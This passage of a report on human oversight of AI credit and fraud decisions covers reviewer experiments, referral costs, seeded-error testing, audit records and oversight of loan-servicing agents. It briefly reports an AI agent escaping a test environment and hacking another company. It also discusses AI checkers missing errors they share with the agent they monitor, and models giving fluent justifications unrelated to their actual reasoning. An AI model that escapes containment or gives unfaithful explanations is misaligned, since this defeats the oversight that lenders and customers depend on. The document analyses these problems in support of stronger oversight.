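| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.05 |

These are correlations, but most have a plausible explanation. For example, one officer noted that an applicant with a pending court case was the plaintiff. A model that counts lawsuits would treat the case as a warning sign, even though the applicant might be about to receive money. The finding on shared home towns is more surprising, because local knowledge could have helped the officer. Favouritism seems to have outweighed any benefit.

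In July 2024 the company began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Chen and colleagues report that private information then added more to profit and personal ties did less damage. Fatigue did more damage, however, so better incentives evidently don't make up for an overfull schedule.

In a parallel from medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the case did.

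This helps to reconcile the view of HIIG, a Berlin research institute for the internet and society, that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases with the car-loan experiment, in which people did worst on complex ones. Loans can be difficult in two ways, which need different treatment. An applicant with six debts, an irregular salary and a recent move is difficult because there are many numbers to weigh, and software is good at that. The freelance translator whose income the software misread is difficult for the software only because it has the wrong figure, and a person with her invoices could decide the case easily. A mid-range score doesn't show which kind of difficulty an applicant presents. Lenders would do better to refer cases to a person because information is missing or contradictory than because the score is borderline.

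The value of a long relationship with the borrower is harder to establish. A bank that has lent to a firm for years may keep lending in a crisis when others pull back. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, matched Italian banks' investments in AI credit scoring with loan records from the year before and the year after Covid-19 broke out. They found that AI investment weakened the usual countercyclical effects of these relationships on firms' credit, investment and employment. Ruzzier (2025), discussing the paper, describes these effects as a kind of insurance. If so, a firm that had counted on its bank's loyalty might lose some protection. But the study compares banks by how much they invested in AI, and AI adoption need not mean that loan officers did less, so it is weak evidence either way about human review.

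### Explanations help some reviewers, given enough information

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company to test whether human evaluators could improve on a machine's recommendations. They varied how much information the evaluators saw and whether the machine explained its recommendation. The evaluators' involvement significantly reduced the default rate when they had both extensive information and an explanation, but neither was enough on its own for them to improve on the machine.

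This is probably because an explanation directs the reviewer's attention to part of the file, but the reviewer needs the rest to see what the system did not account for. For example, the screen might show that an applicant's score is low mainly because of "unstable income". An underwriter who has just the score and that phrase can only agree or guess. With 12 months of bank statements, the underwriter can see that the income stopped for three months of parental leave and then resumed.

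In *The Power of Disagreement*, conflicts between the algorithm's stated factors and its recommendation prompted useful overrides. For instance, the factors might point towards approval while the algorithm recommended refusal. Lu told ASU News that showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective but did not substantially increase how often they disagreed. In terms of the formula, the rationale raised *c* relative to *f*.

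These results assume that the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. A generative model asked to justify a refusal may write reasons that are fluent and consistent but unrelated to what produced the recommendation. That would remove the contradictions that alerted the evaluators.

### Reviewers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments on whether people stop AI from discriminating, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. In the simulated loan, each applicant received tokens that tripled in value and chose how many to pay back to the lender. In the simulated job, applicants added up numbers for five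 minutes. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would repay or perform well.

The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, to choose between two applicants 12 times. A third decided alone, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, with a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female".

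The warning and the grades made little difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, though they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The AI still influenced their decisions. People who decided alone tended to favour women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic AI tended to favour men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. A bank therefore can't infer from frequent overrides that its reviewers are immune to biased recommendations, because they may be overriding the AI for reasons unrelated to the bias.

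Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. This suggests that people did not use the fair AI's advice to discriminate more precisely, but it also means that a fair model doesn't make the final decisions fair. In its summary of the experiment, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

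Lu and Zhang's results are more encouraging. When their evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, gender gaps shrank as accuracy rose. The two experiments are compatible, because reviewers with little else to go on have more room for prejudice. The microloan evaluators had a detailed file to reconsider, while the professionals in the European experiment saw six characteristics per applicant, including gender and nationality.

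Lu also describes the results of *The Power of Disagreement* as a gain in fairness, because fewer qualified applicants were refused. That is a benefit, but it is different from equal treatment, since a lender could halve its wrongful refusals and still wrongly refuse more women than men.

### Ben Green's objection, and a reply

Findings like these led Ben Green to argue that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies and found that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms. Once a person signs off each decision, an agency can adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for any harm it causes.

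The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose another freelancer complains about the software that misread the translator's income, and the lender replies that an underwriter confirmed the refusal. The underwriter relied on the software, and the vendor says its product only makes recommendations. Nobody corrects the income calculation, even though fixing it would help every freelancer, including those who never complain.

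Green (2021) proposes shifting the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. The first step would be easy to apply to a private bank, and a bank that cannot show that its reviewers catch errors should not count them as a reason to trust the model. Banks have no equivalent of the second step, although a supervisor or an independent risk committee could fill part of that role.

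One argument for human review is that it serves purposes besides accuracy. *Better together* links human oversight under the EU's AI Act to a broad idea of fairness that includes accountability and empathy. On this view, a refused applicant benefits from being able to explain her situation to someone who can understand it and has to answer for the result, even if reviewers are no more accurate overall than the software. For similar reasons, courts hear from defendants before sentencing them.

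This is a good argument for review on request, where the applicant speaks and a person responds. It is a much weaker argument for having an underwriter silently confirm 300 recommendations a day, since the applicants never know that the underwriter exists. Green's objection therefore applies to routine sign-off, but customers still have good reason to want a person they can appeal to. The two positions also overlap, because a lender that takes appeals seriously will learn which parts of its software to fix.

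### What carries over to bank staff

None of these experiments reproduces a bank's review process exactly. The table sets out the main differences for those that involved professionals.

| Study | Who decided | Main difference from a bank's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers of goods on credit | They earned money from sales, not interest, and results cover two months |
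| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriters at a US car lender | They replaced the software instead of reviewing it |
| Khoei | Underwriters at US car lenders | They also worked in place of the software, and the key results come from a pandemic |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers at one Chinese lender | They interviewed every applicant, and the data cover approved loans only |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Banking and HR professionals | They earned a few euros for choosing between strangers, with no file to consult |

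The effects of workload and incentives probably carry over best. The Chinese officers were experienced and were lending real money, yet they did worse at the end of the week and when they trailed their colleagues. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, early 2025) reports Green making a similar point about overseers with many cases and tight schedules. There is no obvious reason why trained underwriters elsewhere would be exempt.

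The benefit of private knowledge should also extend to other reviewers, but only if they have such knowledge. The officers in Chen and colleagues' study gained it by talking to applicants for half an hour. An underwriter who spends 90 seconds reviewing the same data the model used has little chance of adding anything.

Automation bias could be a bigger problem in banks than in the European experiment, where reliance on AI was low. Participants could ignore the AI at a cost of a few cents and did not have to explain themselves. A bank employee who must justify each override in writing, and who may be blamed if the loan fails, has good reasons to agree with the AI. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Bank employees, whose salaries depend on their employer, are unlikely to be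 more willing to put fairness first.

None of these studies involved fraud investigators, so a bank can apply little of this evidence directly to fraud review. Investigators work faster than underwriters but often learn within hours whether a payment was genuine, whereas participants in the European experiment complained that they never found out whether their choices were right. Quick feedback may make investigators better at knowing when to distrust a score, but a bank would have to test that on its own staff.

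There is also little evidence on language models used as credit advisers. The lending experiments tested models that score or classify, some of them more than a decade old. Newer systems can read documents and free text, so they can use some of what used to be private knowledge. Costello and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2018, when discretion stopped helping for companies with social media accounts. They took this to mean that models were already using less traditional sources of information. A language model could also read the notes that made the Chinese officers valuable, but someone still has to ask the applicant about the lawsuit and decide whether to believe the answer.

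## Setting up the review and testing that it works

An underwriter who spends half an hour on each application can review about 15 a day. A lender that receives hundreds of applications has to choose which ones the underwriter will review. Before relying on those reviews, it also has to test whether the underwriter catches errors.

### Choosing which cases to refer

A lender can start by comparing costs. Let *p* be an applicant's chance of default, *L* the lender's loss on a bad loan and *G* its gain on a good one. Automatic approval costs *pL* on average, because the lender loses *L* whenever a borrower defaults. Automatic refusal costs (1 − *p*)*G*, the profit the lender gives up on people who would have repaid. The best automatic action is the cheaper of the two, so it costs

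min(*pL*, (1 − *p*)*G*).

Reviewers cost money and make mistakes of their own. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *a* the share of bad loans the reviewer approves and *d* the share of good loans the reviewer declines. Referring the case then costs

*c* + *paL* + (1 − *p*)*dG*,

and the lender should refer it whenever this is less than the cost of the best automatic action.

Suppose a bad loan loses $5,000, a good one earns $500 and a review costs $30. The reviewer approves 30% of bad loans and declines 20% of good ones. If *p* is the probability that a loan is bad, automatic approval and automatic decline have the same expected cost at *p* = 500/5,500, or 9.1%. Without reviewers, the lender would approve every loan below that probability and decline every loan above it. Sending a loan to review has an expected cost of $130 + $1,400*p*, including the reviewer's errors.

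| Chance of default | Approve | Decline | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $490 | $158 | Approve |
| 5% | $250 | $475 | $200 | Review |
| 9.1% | $455 | $455 | $257 | Review |
| 15% | $750 | $425 | $340 | Review |
| 25% | $1,250 | $375 | $480 | Decline |

Review costs less than approval above 130/3,600, or about 3.6%, and less than refusal below 370/1,900, or about 19.5%. If the lender has too few underwriters to review everyone between those two points, it should start with applicants near 9.1%, where a review saves about $197, and work outwards.

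The width of the band depends much more on how good the reviewers are than on what they cost. Doubling the cost of a review to $60 only narrows the band to between 4.4% and 17.9%. But if the reviewers approve 50% of bad loans and decline 40% of good ones, the band shrinks to between 8.5% and 9.6%. If a manager halved the time per case, saving $15, and reviewers then approved half the bad loans instead of 30%, the expected cost for an applicant at the cut-off would rise from $257 to $333.

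The rule counts only the lender's money, so a wrongful refusal counts as $500 in lost profit, however much it harms the applicant. If the lender added $1,000 for that harm, the automatic cut-off would move to 23% and the referral band would run from about 8.7% to 43%. Somebody at the lender has to decide how much weight a customer's harm deserves, because no model can determine that amount.

A legal right to review also applies outside the band. An EU consumer with a 40% chance of default can demand a review of a refusal even though, under the rule, that review isn't worth its cost. A high risk tier may also justify more review. The OCC suggests that uses with higher consequences may warrant "more direct human oversight", so a bank that makes instant credit decisions could have underwriters recheck a random sample of those decisions at every score.

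A random sample also helps with a more basic weakness of the rule. Because the rule relies on *p*, it can miss cases in which the software is wrong but reports high confidence. Shankar, an individual who responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), raised this problem. In one of the FSB's examples, a person steps in when the AI's outputs have low confidence, so the AI's own confidence determines when a person reviews them. Shankar wanted the FSB to ask whether oversight is independent of the system it oversees.

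The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. It recommends building in explicit triggers for human review, such as income records that conflict with what a benefit claimant declared. A lender can use the same trigger for loans and add others for a blank payment history or a doubtful match between the applicant and a credit file. These triggers should apply whatever the score.

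The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The guidance ties how much oversight a use needs to its materiality and risk, and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability, as InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports. The referral formula accounts for the money at stake but not for those three properties of the AI.

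### What a reviewer needs

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

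A bank can avoid repeating this by checking that each reviewer has the relevant skill, information beyond the score, enough time, and the authority to reject, change or stop what the system proposes.

Reviewers need to know how the system fails. An underwriter who can read a freelancer's tax return still needs to know that the software counts only salary payments. Professional experience alone gives limited protection against the system's errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

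The reviewer should see the documents behind the score, and the screen should make them easy to open, because an explanation of the score can't replace them. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS also cites, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The microloan evaluators who benefited from explanations had extensive information to check them against.

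The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Comparing a payslip with the income on the application may take a minute, while judging whether a seasonal business can repay a loan takes much longer. At $45 an hour, the $30 review in the example pays for 40 minutes of a reviewer's time. National Law Review reports the OCC's concern that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight. A bank should therefore set a maximum number of cases per shift and decide in advance what happens when more arrive. Letting the queue grow annoys applicants, but the bank can see the backlog, while it gets no warning if reviewers quietly speed up.

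Underwriters need authority over the system as well as over individual cases. They may need to reject a recommendation or change it, for example by approving a smaller loan. If the same income error turns up ten times in an hour, they also need a way to stop the system, or to reach someone who can, before another hundred applicants are refused. Requiring a written justification only for overrides weakens that authority, so the bank could ask for a short reason whether the underwriter follows the recommendation or overrides it.

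A reviewer can have all four and still not use them. The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who add "fitting intentions" to the conditions for effective oversight, meaning that the reviewer is trying to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an employer can undermine those intentions. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees passed them without checking them properly. A bank that pays underwriters by the number of files closed should expect similarly careless reviews.

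### Showing the recommendation before or after

Most review screens show the recommendation first. This is quick, and it can direct the reviewer to the part of the file that matters. But the reviewer then reads everything else already knowing the recommendation, and may look mainly for reasons to agree with it.

The alternative is to show reviewers the file, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the recommendation. They can still change their minds. In a 2021 online experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two others that forced people to think before relying on an AI. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a bank that chooses its screens by staff satisfaction may end up with less effective ones.

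Asking reviewers for a first opinion takes longer, and some will defend their first answer out of pride when the system has detected something they missed. But it gives the bank data that the usual screen cannot produce. Suppose an underwriter's first opinion differs from the recommendation in 100 cases, and a panel of senior colleagues later finds that the system was right in 60 of them. If the underwriter switched to the system's answer in 55 of those 60 cases (92%) and in 35 of the other 40 (88%), the underwriter is deferring to the system almost regardless of whether it is right.

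Asking staff for their own opinion before they see the AI's recommendation takes a few extra minutes, which is reasonable for a large loan. Where staff must decide in a minute or two, a bank could do this in a random 5% of cases and use those to estimate how much the recommendation sways staff in the rest.

### Telling real review from a nominal click

A low override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. One reviewer finds and overrides all 20. Another reads none of the cases and overrides 20 roughly at random to appear diligent. Both have an override rate of 2%. To tell them apart, the bank needs cases for which it knows, or can later find out, the right answer.

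**Seeded errors** give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. The bank takes old applications for which it has established the correct decision, reverses the recommendation or changes a figure so it no longer matches the documents, and adds them to the normal queue. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Reviewers should know that the bank does this but not which cases are seeded. The bank also needs a technical block to stop any seeded decision from reaching a customer or moving money.

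Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 seeded errors, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, is about 53% to 67%. A bank that had told its risk committee that review catches three-quarters of errors would have to withdraw the claim, but this test could neither confirm nor rule out a claim of 65%. With only 50 seeded errors, the interval would be about 46% to 74%, too wide to be much use. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 370 seeded errors.

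The average catch rate can hide the most useful finding, which is the kind of error reviewers tend to miss. If the seeded errors included 100 misread incomes and 100 debts belonging to somebody else, reviewers might catch 90 of the misread incomes but only 30 of the debts. Extra general training would be a poor response. The bank should find out why reviewers overlook the debts, and perhaps show the name and address on each debt next to the applicant's.

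The test also needs to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. Suppose the same reviewers override 5% of correct recommendations. If the system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 live cases, they would correct 30 of those errors but wrongly override about 48 correct recommendations. Unless the errors they correct are much more serious than the ones they introduce, this bank would do better to send them fewer, better-chosen cases.

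Even a well-run test probably overstates how many errors reviewers catch in practice. The bank can only plant errors that are visible in the file, while some bad loans look sound at the time of review. People also tend to miss rare things more often than common ones, so reviewers who see a planted error every ten cases may catch a larger share than they would if a real one appeared every hundred. Keeping planted errors to 1% or 2% of the queue reduces this effect but makes the test longer. And if only four people reviewed all 200 errors, the result is good evidence about those four but weaker evidence about the next person the bank hires.

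**Blind second review** gives a second underwriter the file from a live case without the system's recommendation or the first underwriter's decision. If first reviewers agreed with the system in 294 of 300 cases and blind reviewers agreed in only 255, seeing the recommendation probably changed the outcome in some of the 39 extra cases. The gap doesn't show who was right, so a senior colleague should decide the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the system.

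Underwriters also disagree with one another, so the bank should have two of them review some cases blind. If the two reviewers agree with each other 88% of the time, but underwriters agree with the software 98% of the time, that suggests people are copying the software.

**Time per case** is easy to measure but can mislead. An underwriter who confirms a refusal in 20 seconds without opening the bank statements hasn't reviewed it, but one who takes ten minutes may have spent nine of them on an unrelated call. How the time varies between files is more informative than the average. Careful reviewers take longer over a 40-page file than a two-page one, and someone who spends 50 seconds on each is probably not reading either. Once staff know that the bank is timing them, some will leave files open for longer, so the bank should use timing to decide which reviews to check more closely, never as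 proof of quality.

**Following up outcomes** is slow, and it works better for approvals than for refusals. If underwriters overrode 400 recommended refusals, the bank can see within a year or two how many of those borrowers defaulted. For refusals, randomly assigning applicants to underwriters helps a little. Suppose two underwriters get comparable applicants, and one approves 70% while the other approves 60%. If their borrowers default at the same rate, the stricter underwriter is turning people away without making the remaining loans safer. With only a few hundred loans each, though, chance alone can easily create or hide a difference in default rates.

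A bank with little money for testing should probably start with seeded errors for its highest-impact use and add blind reviews of a sample. It should also check what happens after an override, because good test results won't last if managers reverse most overrides or if reviewers' bonuses fall when they disagree with the system.

### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

All of these checks depend on records. In Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a workshop on generative AI treats auditable documentation of decisions as one of the features that make a system transparent, alongside human review and adversarial testing. National Law Review advises banks to keep enough to reconstruct material outputs and actions, including inputs, sources, approvals, overrides and system changes. For a lending or fraud decision, a workable file would contain:

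- the data the system received, where each item came from and when
- the versions of the model, cut-off and policy rules in force at that moment
- the score, the recommendation and any explanation the system produced
- the reason the case went to a person, or the rule that let the software decide it alone
- what the reviewer's screen showed, in what order, which documents they opened and for how long
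- the reviewer's identity and authority, their first opinion if the bank asked for one, the final decision and the reason for it
- for an AI agent, each step it took, each tool or database it used, and who approved what
- what the bank told the customer, and any later appeal, correction or reversal.

Banks most often lack a record of what the reviewer's screen showed. Vendors redesign screens, so two years later nobody can tell whether the underwriter saw "income: 400" next to the invoices or had to open another page to find the invoices. Banks can avoid this problem by saving an image of the screen at the time of the review.

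The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. A borrower may default a year or more after approval, and a bank that has deleted its record of the review by then can't learn from the default. Privacy law still limits how long the bank can keep personal data, so the bank should set a retention period for each type of record and write down why it needs that long.

An auditor can test the files by picking 20 decisions at random and asking someone from another department to explain each one from the records alone. That person should be able to tell from the translator's file in the earlier example that the software used an income of 400, why it used that figure, and that no employee looked at the case.

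### When there are more decisions than people can review

Suppose an AI agent that services loans takes 20,000 actions a day. It answers questions, moves payment dates and refunds fees. Ten reviewers who need three minutes per action can approve 1,500 a day. If they had to approve all 20,000, they would have about 13 seconds for each, and their approvals would become nominal.

An organization could instead narrow the agent's authority. If the agent can refund fees of up to $25 but only propose larger refunds, most requests need no approval and reviewers can concentrate on the proposals. This is usually the best place to start, because no one has to monitor for actions the agent can't take.

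A rate limit controls how much damage a fault can do before someone notices. If the agent makes at most 50 refunds an hour of up to $80 each, and a fault takes three hours to discover, the bank loses at most $12,000. At 2,000 refunds an hour, it could lose $480,000. The limit doesn't affect whether any particular refund is right.

Delaying an action gives a person a chance to step in. For example, the agent might wait four hours before changing a customer's bank details and meanwhile send a message to the customer's old phone number. The delay is useful only if someone is watching during those four hours, and it can harm a customer who urgently needs the money.

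Sampling finds faults that the other measures miss. A fault that affects 1% of actions will very probably show up in a random sample of 300. But it would affect 200 customers a day, and the sample would include only about three of them, so the bank would have to search its records for the rest. The bank should also sample large or unusual actions more heavily, because a purely random sample will consist mostly of answered questions.

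The fifth option is a second AI that checks the first. Suppose 400 of the agent's 20,000 actions (2%) are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions. People then have 516 flagged actions to review, well within their capacity, and 80 errors get through. This only works if the checker fails on different cases from the agent. If both run on the same underlying model and 300 of the 400 errors come from misreadings they share, the checker will miss those 300 and catch 80% of the other 100, so 320 errors will get through.

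Shankar's test of independence therefore matters even more for a machine than for a person. A checker is more credible if it uses a different model, works from the original documents instead of the agent's summary, and is the responsibility of a different team. Sometimes a few fixed rules will work better than a second model. For example, a rule that compares the refund with the fee charged will not be affected by the agent's misreading of an email. The bank can test any checker with seeded errors, as it does with its staff.

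### The dispute over scale

Firms and some international bodies increasingly argue that case-by-case review cannot scale to AI agents. The Bank of England's (2026) summary of three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 records the view that the rise of agentic AI challenges the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the behaviour of whole systems. These are the opinions of firms that would otherwise have to pay for the reviewers, and the Bank reported them without endorsing them.

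In May 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors that covers AI from traditional machine learning to agentic systems (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit*, 2026). *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, by the software vendor ipushpull, says the toolkit describes four levels of oversight, from a person deciding everything to an AI acting with no real-time review. It adds that supervisors are expected to work out for themselves which level a firm is really using. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the toolkit also reports that some member authorities are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which it calls "AI as a judge".

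The Bank was reporting what firms had told it, and a regulator can experiment with an AI judge without having concluded that human judges have failed. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* therefore goes too far in reading these two papers as a quiet admission by regulators that human oversight can't keep pace.

The FSB's June 2026 draft argued more directly that watching each decision in real time becomes impractical as agents multiply, because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The draft pointed firms towards "human-in-command", in which people set an agent's boundaries and guardrails but do not approve its individual decisions. It also expected AI monitoring of other AI to become warranted as the number of agents grows, with alerts to people when something drifts.

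The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an earlier version of this argument in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes. She pointed out that companies automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person can't verify every step at the machine's speed and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this an impossible task, and agents that take hundreds of steps have made it harder.

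One of the FSB's case studies suggests that when there are too many cases to review individually, people can review the rules that sort them. The Asian Banker describes a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Its AI agent proposes new detection rules, and its analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. A mistaken approval affects every customer the rule touches, so each rule needs much more careful review than a single payment would.

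The case for keeping individual approval is strongest where the bank can't undo the harm. Monitoring and sampling detect problems after they happen, which is good enough if the bank can then fix them. But once an agent has sent a customer's savings to a criminal, monitoring is mostly useful for working out how much the bank owes.

Guardrails also depend on someone foreseeing the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and CNA lists this among the incidents that have worried policymakers. In its final guidance, the FSB dropped the draft's advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also said that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have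 Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or prompts. A bank that lets an agent work without approvals should review that decision whenever it connects the agent to something new.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because most of what an agent does is easy to reverse. Of the loan-servicing agent's 20,000 daily actions, perhaps 60 would send more than $5,000 out of the bank. Approving those at ten minutes each would take ten hours a day, which two people could manage. The FSB's draft similarly proposed human approval or dual authorisation above a threshold value for agents that handle customers' money. As with small fraud holds, the bank should apply the threshold to a running total, in this case for each customer and payee.

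The hard cases are decisions that are both numerous and difficult to undo, such as thousands of small emergency loans refused each year. A value threshold won't catch any of them. The argument that there are too many decisions for people to review is weaker here, because the bank chose the volume. It can let the software approve these loans but leave refusals to staff, or take on fewer applicants until it has enough staff. Both options cost money, and the second makes some people wait for a loan they need today, so a bank might reasonably prefer a well-tested automated system with prompt appeals. But it should describe that as a decision about cost, because the technology doesn't require it to automate the refusals.

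When a person approves an agent's action, they should check it against the customer's original request. An agent that has misread "pay the March invoice" as "pay the March invoices" will write a clear and consistent summary of the wrong payment, and an approver who reads only the summary will have no reason to stop it.

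## Lending decisions

Lenders keep making decisions about a borrower for as long as the debt lasts. Software may approve the application, set the amount and the interest rate, later cut the credit limit, and choose what help to offer if the borrower falls behind. Mistakes in these decisions do different kinds of harm, so one form of review won't suit them all.

| Decision | What a wrong output can cost the customer | Review that fits |
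|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The loan, and whatever depended on it, such as a car needed for work | An underwriter for contradictory files, and a fresh look for anyone who contests a refusal |
| Amount | A second, dearer loan if the amount is too low, or unmanageable debt if it is too high | Automatic caps based on verified income, with an underwriter for large loans |
| Price | Extra interest for years, usually unnoticed | Regular comparison of prices among similar customers |
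| Limit cut | Money the customer was counting on, and sometimes a lower credit score | A check of a sample before each batch takes effect, and quick reversal |
| Hardship treatment | The car or the home | A conversation with the borrower before any refusal |

Pricing errors are the hardest to catch by reviewing individual cases. On a three-year loan of $10,000, an interest rate of 17% instead of 12% costs the borrower about $880 more, but she received the loan she asked for and has no reason to suspect an error. Few such borrowers will appeal, so the lender has to look for these errors itself.

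Banks cut credit limits in batches, which makes the cuts easier to check. Suppose a bank's model picks 3,000 card accounts for a cut each month. One customer owes $3,900 on a card with an $8,000 limit, and the bank lowers the limit to $4,000. She goes from using 49% of her limit to 98%. Using that much of a limit generally lowers a credit score, so the cut may itself make her look riskier to other lenders. An employee could check 100 of the 3,000 accounts the day before the cuts take effect and stop the batch if several of them make no sense.

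Decisions about hardship requests need the most human attention. Suppose a borrower who has lost her job asks to pause her payments, and the software rejects the request because she has had no income for two months. She starts a new job in three weeks, which a person would learn by asking her. Software can grant a short pause automatically, but someone should speak to the borrower before the lender refuses one, because repossession may follow.

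### A card, a mortgage and a business loan

When card applications are decided instantly, people can only set the approval cut-offs beforehand, then recheck a sample of decisions and hear appeals. A wrongly refused applicant who wins an appeal has lost a few days, and many can get a card elsewhere in the meantime.

A mortgage takes weeks, and an underwriter's time costs almost nothing next to a loan of $320,000, so the lender can afford a thorough human-in-the-loop review. But AI may have done several jobs before the underwriter opens the file. Suppose it reads a nurse's payslips and leaves out her regular overtime because of an unfamiliar label. It records her monthly income as $5,600 instead of $6,900, so her debt payments of $2,400 come to 43% of income instead of 35%. If the lender's limit is 40%, the system will recommend refusal, and its explanation ("debt too high for income") will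 follow logically from the wrong figure. An underwriter who works out the income before looking at the recommendation will find the error. The review also has to finish before the buyer's deadline for arranging finance, because she can lose the house if approval comes a week late.

Generative AI may influence a business loan decision even if it never scores the borrower. Suppose an analyst uses it to draft the credit memo that a credit committee reads before deciding. The company has $900,000 a year available to cover $600,000 in debt payments, a ratio of 1.5, and the bank requires at least 1.25. The draft reports those figures correctly but omits a note in the company's accounts about a new equipment loan, which will add $200,000 a year in payments. Including that loan lowers the ratio to 1.13, below the bank's minimum.

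Checking an AI-drafted credit memo sentence by sentence would catch an invented figure but not an omitted loan, because every sentence can be true even if the memo leaves out a debt. The analyst should first go through the borrower's accounts and list the debts, guarantees, lawsuits and events since the year-end, then compare that list with the draft. The credit committee adds little protection, since its members all read the same memo and will miss the same loan. The OCC puts summaries for credit memos in Tier 3. A draft that also recommends approval has more influence on the decision, so a bank would do better to treat it as Tier 2.

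### The duty to give reasons

Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons. Under the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify a consumer of its decision. The reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks giving more than four is unlikely to help.

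The lender must not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. For someone like the freelance translator, a notice that gives "income" as the reason would be accurate but would not reveal that the software had misread her income.

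When software and a person both take part, the reasons have to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. Take the lender that declines scores below 560, approves scores of 600 or more and refers the rest:

- If the software declines an applicant with 540 points, the reasons come from the scored factors.
- If an applicant with 620 points passes the score but an underwriter then declines the loan, the reasons are the ones the underwriter acted on, even if the model scored the same factors.
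- If an underwriter declines an applicant with 585 points after a referral, the reasons come from both.

When an underwriter overrides a model's approval, a letter template that always prints the model's reasons will give the wrong reasons for the denial. Generative AI creates a similar risk in business lending because it can write a fluent letter that attributes the denial to a "weak industry outlook" when the committee never discussed the industry.

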